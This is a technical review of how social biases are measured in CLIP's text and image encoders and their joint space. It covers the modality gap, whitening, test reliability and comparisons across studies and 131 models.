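Bias can also carry over from the text encoder. The text-only and image-as-target tests share $a_T$, so text-only bias reaches the image-as-target test to the extent that $g_T$ and $g_I$ agree along $a_T$. *Bias Begets Bias* includes a theorem for this case. Suppose that "doctor" is closer to "male doctor" than to "female doctor" in the text encoder, and that every image of a male or female doctor lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the matching phrase. Then the gap between the two sets of images in their scores for "doctor" is within $2\varepsilon$ of the gap between the two phrases' scores.

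The theorem is correct, but its condition is far too strict for CLIP, whose image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint space. If a photograph and its caption have a cosine of 0.30, the distance between them is 1.18 and $2\varepsilon$ is at least 2.37. No two cosines can differ by more than 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing. For a text gap of 0.05, it would guarantee a bias in the same direction only if images and phrases had cosines above 0.9996. The four products suggest a weaker condition, that the difference between the image vectors agrees with the difference between the phrase vectors. If images of male and female doctors are both displaced from their phrases by the same vector, the displacement cancels in $g_I$, and the bias carries over in full however large the displacement is.

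### Whether image and text directions agree in CLIP

The best evidence for agreement comes from image editing. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) report in *DeltaSpace* that the difference between two images' CLIP vectors points in much the same direction as the difference between their captions' vectors. They used this property to build a system that learns to edit pictures from differences between image vectors, without any text, and then takes its instructions from differences between text vectors, such as "face with smile" minus "face". A similar system trained on the image vectors themselves turned every face into much the same average face when given text vectors.

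The editing results show that image and text differences agree well enough for editing visible features such as a smile, but not how closely they agree. Lyu and colleagues illustrate the agreement with a two-dimensional t-SNE plot, which preserves which points are neighbours but not the angles between vectors. Image and text differences may also agree less well for abstract qualities such as pleasantness or competence than for smiles, since a caption can describe a smile directly.

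*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) compared the cosine between two images with the cosine between their captions, over many pairs from a captioned photo collection. For CLIP's own two encoders, the two cosines typically differed by about 0.15, which is 2.9 times the typical difference for two similar text models. For an image model and a text model with no joint training, they differed by about 0.17, or 3.3 times that baseline. By this measure, contrastive training had barely brought CLIP's two encoders closer together.

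A discrepancy of 0.15 is large beside a bias numerator of 0.02 or 0.05, but much of it probably has no effect on an association test. If every image-image cosine were higher than the matching text-text cosine by the same amount, the discrepancy would be large, but the differences in an association test would not change. A result from Gideoni and colleagues hints that such offsets contribute to measured discrepancies. CLIP's image encoder differed from DINOv3, another image encoder, by 10.9 times the baseline, far more than DINOv3 differed from the text model. It is more likely that CLIP's cosines cover a different range than that two image encoders disagree about the content of pictures more than an image model and a text model do.

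Their analogy test avoids this problem because it uses difference vectors. If king is to queen as man is to woman, the difference between "king" and "queen" should match the difference between "man" and "woman". Gideoni and colleagues collected pictures for 746 concepts and checked 15,455 analogies, counting a success when the right answer was among the ten nearest concepts. All the text models succeeded more than 75 percent of the time, and all the image models less than 45 percent. CLIP's text encoders did worst among the text models, and its image encoders did best among the image models. Gideoni and colleagues think that contrastive training makes each encoder more like the other.

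A social difference such as gender may therefore have a consistent direction in the text encoder but a less consistent one in the image encoder. However, the test covers many things besides people, and some, such as countries and cities, are hard to photograph. Gideoni and colleagues note that these may account for much of the failure.

Each encoder can hold information that the joint score misses. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that image-text cosines distinguished correct captions from versions with the words rearranged only after the text vectors had passed through a learned linear map. The information was therefore already in the vectors, but not in directions that the two encoders shared. A stereotype could be present in one encoder and absent from the joint score for the same reason, although this experiment did not involve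 social groups.

*Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) offers a possible mechanism. It breaks each vector into a small number of active concepts, each with its own direction. Many of these concepts respond almost exclusively to one modality, even though their directions do not separate images from texts and so appear usable by both. A concept that responds only to images could add to $g_I$ and $a_I$, and hence to image-only bias, while being largely absent from $a_T$.

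A group vector is an average difference, so it describes only part of what an encoder holds about a group. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, removed from CLIP's image vectors the single direction most useful to a linear classifier for predicting gender. A new classifier trained on the resulting vectors still had an accuracy of 0.93, down from 0.95. They had to remove ten directions to bring accuracy down to 0.59, near the 0.50 expected from guessing. Of the 100 coordinates most useful for predicting gender on FairFace, only 40 were also among the 100 most useful on FACET, compared with about 20 expected by chance.

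The four products are still exact for any given set of stimuli, since the numerator of $d$ uses only the average differences. But $g_I$ may differ between face portraits and everyday photographs, and a bias that carries over for one may not carry over for the other. This could help explain why the association test changed sign between FairFace and UTKFace.

None of this work establishes how well the text and image directions agree for a social attribute in CLIP. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, the text-only and image-only scores for gender and science had opposite signs. This shows a disagreement, but not whether it comes from the group vectors, the attribute vectors, or both, because both differ between the two tests. An audit can find the source with the vectors it already has by computing all four products and the cosines between $a_I$ and $a_T$ and between $g_I$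 and $g_T$.

Those cosines need a baseline, because a difference vector from a few dozen stimuli is noisy and noise lowers its cosine with anything else. The auditor can split the pleasant and unpleasant pictures into random halves, compute $a_I$ from each half and take the cosine between the results. If that cosine is 0.6, the full picture set could reach a cosine of about 0.87 with a noise-free word vector, so a cosine of 0.46 would point to a real disagreement between the picture and word vectors. If it is only 0.15, the ceiling falls to about 0.51, and 0.46 is close to the maximum. The word list needs the same check.

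## Making scores from different encoders comparable

If an audit of a CLIP model gives a $d$ of 1.2 for gender and pleasantness in both the text and image encoders, the match could easily be a coincidence rather than a sign that the encoders are equally biased.

The two tests use different numbers and kinds of stimuli. With eight names per group, a standard approximation gives the text score a 95 percent interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.6. With 40 photographs per group, the interval for the image score is about 0.9 to 1.4. Words such as "happy" and pictures of rainbows also express somewhat different ideas of pleasantness.

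The spread of the associations also differs, because photographs of people vary in clothing, light and background, while short phrases built on one template vary in little except the name. If the two groups' average associations differ by 0.012 and the standard deviation is 0.010, $d$ is 1.2, the same as for a difference of 0.060 with a standard deviation of 0.050.

CLIP's loss compares only images with captions, so training also doesn't put cosines within each encoder on a common scale. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Mind the Gap* that the cosine between two CLIP vectors averages 0.47 for images and 0.51 for captions. Cosines between images and texts are typically lower and vary less.

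### The modality gap

Liang and colleagues took 5,000 image-caption pairs from MS-COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and averaged CLIP's image vectors and caption vectors separately. The two averages were 0.82 apart, a separation called the modality gap. For comparison, two vectors of length one at right angles are 1.41 apart. In *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, Levi and Gilboa (2024) found that a linear classifier could tell every image from every caption in MS-COCO using only two of CLIP's 512 coordinates.

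According to *Mind the Gap*, the gap between image and text embeddings exists before training. A deep network with random weights maps almost all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions. In an untrained image network, the embeddings of any two inputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. Two encoders with different random weights have different cones, which separates their embeddings.

Training then preserves the gap between image and text vectors. When Liang and colleagues moved a trained CLIP model's image and caption vectors toward each other, the contrastive loss rose at CLIP's own temperature of 0.01 but fell at higher temperatures. In small CLIP models they trained from scratch with ordinary initialization, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. When they rotated the text vectors onto the image vectors before training, it still grew from 0.04 to 0.75.

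Later papers disagree about what causes the modality gap. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) simulates training with the proposed causes removed, still finds a gap, and attributes it to the contrastive loss. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reviews other proposed causes, including mismatched pairs, too little training, and an imbalance between the information in images and in captions.

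*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed mechanism for the gap. It starts from two tight, separate clusters, one of images and one of captions. A caption that lies nearer to the images than other captions do gets a larger share of the softmax probability, so training pushes it back harder. This evens out the captions' positions along the line between the clusters, and the same happens to the images. The separation along that line then adds the same amount to every image-caption distance. Adding a constant to every distance doesn't change the softmax, so under the conditions of the proof the loss no longer acts on the gap, and training aligns the clusters only in the remaining directions. The gap ends up at right angles to the differences among images and among captions, though only approximately in real models.

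### Why a shift cancels out of d

Let $w$ be the unit vector of a target item and $v$ the attribute difference vector, so that the item's association is $w\cdot v$. Now add the same vector $m$ to every image vector and leave the lengths as they come out. In the image-as-target test, each photograph's association becomes

$$(w+m)\cdot v = w\cdot v + m\cdot v$$

Every photograph's association rises by the same amount, $m\cdot v$, which changes neither the difference between the group means nor the standard deviation. In the text-as-target test, the images are the attributes, and $m$ cancels out of $v$ because it appears in both averages. In the image-only test, $v$ is unchanged and every association rises by $m\cdot v$. The score $d$ therefore stays the same in all three tests.

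An auditor could therefore subtract the average image vector from every image and the average text vector from every text without changing $d$ in any test. The distance between the image and text clusters cannot by itself explain why an image-only score and a cross-modal score disagree.

Rescaling the shifted vectors to length one, as Liang and colleagues did in their experiments, breaks the cancellation. In the earlier example, the associations were 0.06 and 0.04 in one group and 0.01 and −0.01 in the other, and $d$ was 1.86. If a shift adds 0.10 to each association and leaves the four vectors with lengths of 1.3, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.2, dividing by those lengths gives 0.123, 0.093, 0.100 and 0.075, and $d$ falls to 1.20.

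It matters whether an auditor centres the vectors before or after CLIP scales them to length one. Levi and Gilboa found that, before scaling, the distance from the origin to the centre of the image vectors is 0.94 times the typical distance from the vectors to their centre. For text vectors, the ratio is 1.03. Centring before scaling would therefore change the vectors' lengths a great deal.

Some other measures change even under a pure shift. The single-category score has no comparison group to cancel the extra $m\cdot v$, so that term stays in the numerator unless the shift is perpendicular to the attribute difference, as in the idealised gap that Chowers and colleagues describe.

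Changing the gap between image and text embeddings can also change how CLIP labels images. Liang and colleagues widened the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 and repeated the FairFace test with crime-related labels. The share of white faces that received such a label fell from 15.5 to 13.2 percent, and the share of Black faces from 1.0 to 0.8 percent. Liang and colleagues present this as a fairness gain. But apart from the rescaling, moving every image by the same vector only adds a constant to each label's score, and that constant is the same for every face. This makes "criminal" a less likely answer overall without changing the difference in how the model treats the groups, and white faces still received a crime-related label about sixteen times as often as Black faces.

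### Are similarities inside one encoder trustworthy?

A shift doesn't change how the vectors are arranged within each cluster. Mistretta and colleagues argue that this arrangement can itself be a problem, because cosines between two images, or between two texts, may not reflect how similar the inputs are. They call this intra-modal misalignment. In their retrieval experiments, they converted each query image into a text vector by fitting an artificial word that, placed after "a photo of", brought the text vector as close as possible to the image's vector. They converted text queries into image vectors in the same way, by fitting artificial image patches.

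| Model and task | Direct comparison | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, finding similar images | 39.2 | 41.2 |
| CLIP, finding similar captions | 37.7 | 40.6 |
| CLIP, labelling images | 61.9 | 56.4 |
| SLIP, finding similar images | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned to close the gap, finding similar images | 27.0 | 24.2 |

The scores are mean average precision, except for labelling, where they are accuracy. The labelling row is the control because the original comparison there is already between image and text. Converting the image made those results worse, so conversion does not improve every vector. Conversion barely helped SLIP, which adds an image-only loss to CLIP's training. Mistretta and colleagues conclude that an image-only loss or a smaller gap reduces the misalignment, though the model without a gap was much worse at the task overall.

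Herzog and Wang got larger gains without converting anything. They kept only the directions along which prompts for ordinary object names vary most, and compared images within that subspace. For the larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, the score rose from 53.7 to 61.3, compared with 57.0 using conversion. The step also helped SLIP (35.6 to 39.4) and SigLIP 2 (58.6 to 64.4), which have image-only losses, so the absence of such a loss cannot explain why it works. It slightly worsened results on driving photographs, where the task was to match weather or time of day.

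This favours their explanation that conversion helps by discarding irrelevant detail, though they acknowledge that they have not ruled out misalignment. Neither group tested social bias, but irrelevant detail also affects an image-only $d$. Backgrounds and lighting add to the standard deviation of the photographs' associations, which can lower the score without making the model less biased. Restricting the vectors to object names would remove some of that variation, but it might also remove information about gender or race.

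### Uneven spread and whitening

If vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, those directions dominate every cosine. Suppose two photographs of group $X$ have coordinates (0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, −0.1), two of group $Y$ have (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1), and the attribute difference vector is (0.1, 0.1). The groups differ only on the first coordinate. Ignoring the scaling to length one, $d$ is 1.41. Stretching the second coordinate by a factor of three in all the image vectors, including those for the attributes, leaves the difference between the group means at 0.02 but lowers $d$ to 0.22. If the groups differed on the stretched coordinate, stretching could raise $d$ instead.

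CLIP's vectors are spread unevenly. Levi and Gilboa found that a few coordinates vary far more than the rest and that many are correlated, so each modality forms its own tilted ellipsoid. Magistri and colleagues found directions in the product of the two projection matrices that mostly carry information about one modality. The uneven spread can therefore distort text-only and image-only scores by different amounts.

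Whitening is a way to even out the spread. Ono and colleagues used a version of it that moves the vectors as little as possible:

1. Encode up to 100,000 words or sentences from a reference collection, here Wikipedia articles. Compute the average vector $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the vectors vary in each direction.
2. Replace each word vector $x$ in the test with $z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$. This shrinks directions of high variance and stretches those of low variance until all are about equal. A small constant, 0.001, keeps directions with almost no variance from blowing up.
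3. Compute $d$ and the p-value from the new vectors.

They applied it to GloVe, word2vec, BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and two models that had contrastive training on text, SimCSE versions of BERT and RoBERTa. With ten standard tests for each model, there were 70 results. Whitening left the significance of 48 unchanged, removed it from 12 and created it in 10, so 31 percent changed status. Some scores moved a long way:

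| Model | Test | Original $d$ | Whitened $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | −0.87 | 1.05 |
| GPT-2 | Mathematics and arts, male and female terms | −0.58 | 0.69 |
| SimCSE-BERT | Mathematics and arts, male and female terms | 0.47 | 1.18 |
| GloVe | European and African American names, pleasantness | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | Instruments and weapons, pleasantness | 1.47 | 0.15 |

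The instruments and weapons test is the most informative because the right answer is known. GPT-2, whose vectors originally had an average cosine of 0.997, gave the right answer only after whitening, which also raised the correlation between its cosines and human ratings of word similarity from 0.26 to 0.62. But whitening made SimCSE-RoBERTa fail the same test, so the whitened score can't be assumed to be the true one. Eight of the 12 results that lost significance were race tests. Whitening may have removed an artefact from those results, or it may have shrunk a direction that encoded a real prejudice, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

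Ono and colleagues did not test CLIP. The most similar models they tested were the two SimCSE ones, which were also trained contrastively and had average cosines of 0.39 and 0.48. Seven of their 20 results changed status. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) finds that CLIP's raw vectors are far from evenly spread and whitens them, but to model the space, not to measure bias.

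Whitening the embeddings of a CLIP model requires a separate mean and covariance matrix for each encoder. Image and text embeddings form separate clusters, so a shared mean would fall in the empty space between them, and a shared covariance matrix would include the gap between them as variance. The reference sets must also be large, because a covariance matrix in 512 dimensions has 131,328 distinct entries. A set of 5,000 captioned photographs would give a poor estimate, and whitening magnifies the errors in the directions that vary least.

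The content of the reference set matters as much as its size. If the set consists of portraits, half of them of women, gender will be one of the main ways the vectors vary, and whitening will shrink the gender difference. Whitening with a set of general photographs will shrink it less, so an auditor should try both.

Whitening each encoder with its own matrix also complicates the cross-modal tests. The product of an image vector $x$ and a text vector $y$ (each with its mean subtracted) becomes $x^\top\Sigma_I^{-1/2}\Sigma_T^{-1/2}y$, which is not what CLIP's training optimised or what an image search uses. The auditor should check that whitened images still match their own captions, but even if they do, only the raw cross-modal score describes the deployed model.

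### How noise hides a real relationship

To find out whether unimodal bias predicts cross-modal bias, an auditor correlates the two scores across models or stereotypes. Noise in either score weakens the correlation. A score's reliability is the share of its variance that reflects real differences rather than the accident of which stimuli the test used. If the errors in the two scores are independent,

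$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{rel}_1\,\text{rel}_2}$$

If both tests have a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as $0.8\times0.6=0.48$. Across ten stereotypes, a correlation of 0.48 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.16, so an auditor might well report that the two levels are unrelated.

The errors are often not independent, however. A text-only test and an image-as-target test share their attribute words, and an odd word can shift both scores in the same direction. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, they add $0.4\times0.5=0.20$ to the observed correlation, so two unrelated biases would appear related. The auditor can avoid this by using a different half of the stimuli for each test.

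To estimate reliability, the auditor splits each set of stimuli at random into halves, computes $d$ from each half for every model, and correlates the two lists of scores. Half a test is noisier than the full test, so the auditor corrects the correlation $r$ with the Spearman-Brown formula, $2r/(1+r)$. A correlation of 0.43 between halves gives a reliability of 0.60 for the full test. Averaging over many random splits is best, and all pictures found with one search word, or all sentences built on one name, should stay in the same half. Dividing the observed correlation between two tests by $\sqrt{\text{rel}_1\,\text{rel}_2}$, where $\text{rel}_1$ and $\text{rel}_2$ are their reliabilities, estimates the true correlation, but the estimate is unstable when reliability is low and can even exceed 1.

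This would help interpret the 131-model study. Ghate and colleagues found that scores for age and race varied more across models than scores for flowers and insects, and they attributed this to the complexity of social concepts. Noisier stimuli for social groups would produce the same pattern.

For a single model, a bootstrap interval shows the uncertainty in each score. The auditor resamples each set of stimuli with replacement, keeping its size, and recomputes $d$. After a few thousand repeats, the interval is the range that covers the middle 95 percent of the $d$ values. With only eight names per group, the interval is rough and usually too narrow.

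### A checklist for comparable scores

1. Match the concepts across modalities. For example, the search words behind Steed and Caliskan's pleasant and unpleasant pictures can also serve as the text attributes. For the groups, a phrase such as "a photo of a woman" has a natural counterpart in photographs, while a first name does not.
2. Take all vectors after the projection, scale them to length one, and do not try to close the modality gap before testing.
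3. Run a non-social baseline, such as flowers and insects, at all four levels. In the 131-model study its average $d$ was above 1 at each of them.
4. Divide each group's raw difference in association by the baseline's. If flowers and insects differ by 0.060 in the text encoder and by 0.100 in the image encoder, the gender differences of 0.012 and 0.060 from the opening example are 20 and 60 percent of the baseline, although both give a $d$ of 1.2. Raw differences suit this better than $d$, which cannot exceed 2.
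5. Compare models with their baselines in view. Ghate and colleagues found that models with higher baseline scores also tended to do better on image classification and retrieval, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. A better model may therefore have larger association scores of every kind, social ones included.
6. Report raw and whitened scores side by side, as Ono and colleagues recommend, and name the reference set.
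7. Give the reliability of each test and a bootstrap interval for the difference between levels. A significant score in the text encoder and a non-significant one in the image encoder do not show that the two differ.
8. Correct for the number of tests. Five stereotypes at four levels make 20 tests. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, or 0.0025, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Groups of five items can never pass the first comparison, because their smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/252, or 0.004. Groups of six can, at 1/924.

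## Comparing unimodal and cross-modal scores

If bias carries over from the encoders to the joint space, a model's unimodal and cross-modal scores should correlate. Few researchers have published both kinds of score for the same model. The most complete set covers many pairs of social groups in a single CLIP model. A larger study covers 131 models, but only three kinds of social bias.

### Fifteen pairs of groups in one model

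Janghorbani and de Melo tested the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP on religion, nationality, disability and sexual orientation. Their cross-modal score comes from the image-as-target test. Fifteen pairs of groups have all three scores, including these ten:

| First group | Second group | Cross-modal | Text only | Image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim | Christian | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.61 |
| Muslim | Buddhist | 1.62 | 0.69 | 1.53 |
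| Jewish | Buddhist | 1.61 | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| Christian | Buddhist | −0.75 | −0.99 | −0.35 |
| Hindu | Buddhist | −0.52 | 0.06 | −0.11 |
| Arab | American | 1.28 | 1.79 | 1.56 |
| Mexican | American | 1.13 | 1.75 | 1.20 |
| Mexican | Arab | −0.32 | 0.24 | −0.92 |
| Physically disabled | Not disabled | 1.25 | 1.03 | 1.35 |
| LGBTQ | Heterosexual | 1.67 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

A positive score means that the first group is closer to the unpleasant side. Janghorbani and de Melo ran the unimodal tests to learn which encoder contributes more to the bias, but they did not calculate how closely the three scores agree. Over all fifteen pairs, the cross-modal score correlates at 0.93 with the image-only score and 0.70 with the text-only score, and the two unimodal scores correlate at 0.72. The image-only score has the same sign as the cross-modal score in all fifteen pairs, and the text-only score does in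 thirteen.

These correlations depend slightly on which group in each pair comes first, which is arbitrary. Swapping the two groups flips the sign of all three scores for that pair, and this changes an ordinary correlation. A correlation computed without subtracting the averages does not depend on the order. It is 0.97 between the image-only and cross-modal scores, 0.87 between the text-only and cross-modal scores, and 0.88 between the image-only and text-only scores.

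Either way, the image-only score is the better predictor. After controlling for it, the text-only score adds almost nothing, with a partial correlation of 0.13. This is consistent with CLIP's joint bias coming mainly from its image encoder, but does not establish it.

### Why the image encoder may not dominate

The cross-modal and image-only tests use the same photographs of people, so their numerators, $g_I\cdot a_T$ and $g_I\cdot a_I$, share the factor $g_I$. The words and pictures for pleasantness are the same for every pair of groups, so all the variation between pairs comes from $g_I$. If the Flickr photographs of one group happen to show more poverty or conflict, both scores rise. The text-only test shares the word list with the cross-modal test, but that list does not change from pair to pair.

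The text-as-target test, which Janghorbani and de Melo did not run, would give the text encoder the same advantage, because it uses the same phrases as the text-only test. If the text-only score were the better predictor there, the 0.93 would reflect the choice of targets rather than a stronger image encoder.

The published formula takes the largest cosine with each word list, although the text describes taking the mean. If the code followed the formula, the products only roughly describe these scores.

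The text-only scores are also noisier because each group has only about 20 phrases, which Janghorbani and de Melo give as a reason why some scores differ. If the text-only score had a reliability of 0.7, that alone would lower a true correlation of 0.83 to an observed 0.70.

The fifteen pairs also overlap, with Muslims and Buddhists each appearing in four. The fourteen groups fall into four categories, which allows at most ten independent comparisons: four among five religions, three among four nationalities, two among three disability groups and one for sexual orientation. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between 0.93 and 0.70 if all fifteen pairs count as independent, and about 0.07 if only ten do. The number of independent comparisons may be below ten, since Janghorbani and de Melo found that CLIP's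 vectors for the Muslim and Arab photographs overlap.

Many scores are also close to the maximum of 2. Six of the fifteen cross-modal scores lie between 1.61 and 1.72 and so look nearly equal, but on Cohen's scale, which has no maximum, they range from 2.7 to 3.4. Converting every score to that scale lowers the cross-modal score's correlation with the image-only score to 0.89 and with the text-only score to 0.38. The maximum therefore does not explain why the image-only score predicts better, but it makes the text-only score look like a better predictor than it is.

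The four pairs with the lowest cross-modal scores (Christian-Buddhist, Hindu-Buddhist, Mexican-Arab and Muslim-Jewish) produce much of the agreement. Among the other eleven, the correlation with the image-only score falls to 0.51 and the correlation with the text-only score becomes −0.48. Leaving out low scores narrows the range, which weakens any correlation, and eleven pairs are too few to establish a negative one. But the table shows a reason for the reversal, which is that the text encoder's largest biases concern nationality, while the joint space's concern religion and sexual orientation. An auditor who used the text-only scores to decide which stereotypes to investigate first in this model would choose the wrong ones.

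The agreement in signs is also less impressive than it looks, because Janghorbani and de Melo chose their pairs from social research on existing prejudice and mostly put the disfavoured group first. Twelve of the fifteen pairs are positive at all three levels, but someone who knew the prejudices might have guessed this. The other three pairs are a harder test. The image-only score has the right sign for all three, and the text-only score for only one.

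Some of the negative words describe a group literally. The words closest to the photographs of physically disabled people were "paralyzed" and "crippled", and "undocumented" was closest to the photographs of Mexicans. A photograph of a wheelchair user can be close to "paralyzed" because the word fits the picture. Such matches raise the cross-modal score, and probably the text-only score, but don't show that the model associates disability with unpleasantness in general. The image-only score uses no words, though its pictures of injury may have a similar effect.

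### Signs across 131 models

A single model can show whether the scores agree across stereotypes, but testing whether models with more biased encoders also have more biased joint spaces requires many models. Ghate and colleagues collected 131: nine of OpenAI's original CLIP models, 29 trained on English-language parts of the LAION-5B dataset, and 93 others from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that reproduces and extends CLIP. The models have between 102 million and 5 billion parameters and cover 26 training datasets and 55 architectures.

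Of the 26 association tests, five are image-only, eight are text-only, five use images as targets and eight use text as targets. The text tests outnumber the image tests because they represent race in three ways and gender in two. The average effect sizes have these signs, where plus means agreement with the association documented in people:

| Groups compared | Text only | Text as target | Image as target | Image only |
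|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | + | + | + | + |
| Instruments and weapons | + | + | + | + |
| Women and men | + | + | + | + |
| European and African Americans | + | + | − | + |
| Young and old people | + | + | − | − |

Age bias has opposite signs in the text and image encoders, and the same reversal appears in the joint space. The two cross-modal tests have opposite signs, each matching the encoder that supplies its groups, so there is no single cross-modal age bias. The sign depends on whether names or photographs represent the groups. The average over all tests is 0.007, so an auditor who pooled the four levels would report no age bias.

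For race, by contrast, the image-only and image-as-target tests have average scores with opposite signs, even though they use the same photographs of people. The difference must come from how the tests represent pleasantness. Nine of the 25 pleasant pictures show lakes, while the pleasant words include "joyful" and "generous". The unpleasant pictures show fires, wars and dead bodies, and two show Ku Klux Klan rallies. Those two are a poor choice for a race test, because the model may link a picture of white supremacists with either racial group. Recomputing the image-only and text-as-target scores without them would show how much the scores depend on them.

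The four signs for race also rule out the simplest version of carry-over, in which both encoders share a single pleasantness direction. Each of the vectors $g_I$, $g_T$, $a_I$ and $a_T$ would then reduce to a signed number, and each test's numerator would be the product of two of these numbers. Each number appears in exactly two tests, so the product of all four numerators would be a product of squares, which cannot be negative. The number of negative scores would therefore have to be even, but race has one. Age has two, so its signs are consistent with a shared direction.

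This argument strictly applies only to one model with one set of stimuli, whereas the signs in the table come from averages over 131 models and, for text, over several tests. Race scores average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.55 across all levels, and age scores have a standard deviation of 0.74, so some individual models could have a consistent pattern. The check is easy to run on one model, and an odd number of clearly negative scores would show that no single direction can account for its bias.

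Anyone who reuses the gender scores should also check their direction. Ghate and colleagues say a positive score means women are closer to pleasantness, but their list of stimuli puts men first.

To find out what makes some models more biased than others, they fitted a regression to all 3,406 effect sizes, with training data, architecture, model size and dataset size as predictors and a separate baseline for each kind of test. They used Conceptual 12M as the reference dataset because they expected it to produce the least bias. Compared with models trained on it, models trained on DFN, a dataset filtered by a neural network, had effect sizes 0.61 higher on average. For seven other families of datasets, including OpenAI's and LAION's, the difference was between 0.31 and 0.40. No architecture had a significant effect at their threshold of 0.01, and neither did model size. Dataset size had a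 small positive effect that also missed the threshold (p = 0.037), but this doesn't show that dataset size is irrelevant.

The regression supports the claim that training data matter, but its effect sizes are an imperfect measure of social bias. Almost a third of them come from the tests on flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, so part of the dataset effect is a stronger association between certain objects and pleasantness. Eight of the 26 tests also use names, which Conceptual 12M removes, so models trained on it may score low partly because the names are unfamiliar.

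The regression estimates a single effect for each dataset across all four levels, so it cannot show whether a dataset that raises text-only bias also raises cross-modal bias.

### The missing correlation

Ghate and colleagues correlate each unimodal and cross-modal score with the model's performance on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks, but they do not report any correlation between the unimodal and cross-modal scores themselves. Their released code and data would allow this calculation. For example, an analyst could correlate the text-only and image-as-target effect sizes for race across the 131 models, then do the same with the image-only scores.

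The models are not independent, so the result would need careful interpretation. With 131 independent models, a correlation above about 0.17 would be significant at the 0.05 level. If models trained on the same data behave alike, the effective sample size is closer to 26, the number of datasets, and the threshold rises to about 0.39. The datasets are related too. LAION kept an image-caption pair only if OpenAI's ViT-B/32 CLIP model, the same model Janghorbani and de Melo tested, placed the image and caption close together. That model's associations may therefore have influenced which pairs later models learned from. Resampling whole datasets instead of single models would give a more realistic interval, but it would not remove the dependence this filtering creates.

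Model quality could also make the scores correlate. For instruments and weapons, performance has a correlation of 0.81 with the image-only score and 0.75 with the image-as-target score. If performance were the only link between the two scores, their correlation would be 0.81 × 0.75, or about 0.61. For gender, performance has correlations of −0.27 with the text-only score and −0.51 with the image-as-target score, so the same calculation gives only 0.14. A strong correlation between unimodal and cross-modal bias would therefore be more informative for gender than for objects. Reporting both correlations would show how much of the agreement is specific to people.

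### Opposite signs in one model

Some evidence that the two encoders differ comes from within one CLIP model. In *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, Haoyu Zhang, Yangyang Guo and Mohan Kankanhalli ran six types of association test on the text encoder, using SEAT, and on the image encoder, using iEAT. Two types test gender stereotypes, one about career versus family and the other about science versus liberal arts. The other four test how age, skin tone, weight and race are associated with pleasantness.

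The significant biases were on careers in the image encoder, and on race and science in the text encoder. The text encoder's science score was negative, meaning that it placed women closer to science and men closer to liberal arts, the reverse of the stereotype. The image encoder's science score was slightly positive.

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli conclude that the two encoders have different biases, so researchers should not treat them alike when trying to remove bias. This is plausible, but the evidence is modest. Their loosest significance threshold is p < 0.1, so twelve tests on an unbiased model would produce about 1.2 significant results by chance. The text and image tests also use different stimuli. A list of science words and a set of science pictures may emphasise different fields, and that mismatch would look like a difference between the encoders.

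They did not run any cross-modal test, so their results cannot show which encoder the joint score follows. However, the two unimodal scores for gender and science have opposite signs, so at least one of them must fail to predict the sign of the joint score. Because the image score is close to zero, a negative joint score would not be surprising, while a large positive one would be hard to trace to either encoder alone. The stimuli for all the missing tests already exist, and running the tests would add twelve cross-modal scores.

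These results are compatible with the strong agreement in Janghorbani and de Melo's data. Their pairs include some of the most widespread prejudices, and all three scores exceed 0.8 for most pairs. The text and image scores had opposite signs for Hindus and Buddhists and for Mexicans and Arabs, where the text score was 0.24 or less. The encoders may usually agree on strong, widely shared prejudices but not reliably on weaker or more specific ones. Gender and science doesn't fit this explanation well, since its text score was large.

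### The same captions behind both scores

Even a strong correlation between the levels would have a rival explanation in the image-caption pairs that train both encoders.

Girrbach and colleagues measured how strong such patterns are in LAION-400M. They used automatic tools to find and label about 200 million people in its pictures, then checked which of them had captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. People labelled as Middle Eastern appeared with these words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. Men appeared 57 percent more often than expected and Black people 51 percent more often, while white and East Asian people each appeared 22 percent less often. Among captions with positive or negative sentiment, 40 percent were negative for pictures of Middle Eastern people, the highest share of any group. The share was 33 percent for men and 21 percent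 for women.

These figures fit the scores at every level. CLIP places Muslims and Arabs closer to unpleasantness in text, in images and across the two, and on average the 131 models place women closer to pleasantness at all four levels. One set of captions could cause all of this. A caption about terrorism that mentions an Arab country leads the text encoder to associate the two. Training moves the photographs paired with such captions toward them, along with photographs of explosions, so the two kinds of photograph become closer to each other. The match is only suggestive for Janghorbani and de Melo's model, because OpenAI has not released the model's training data.

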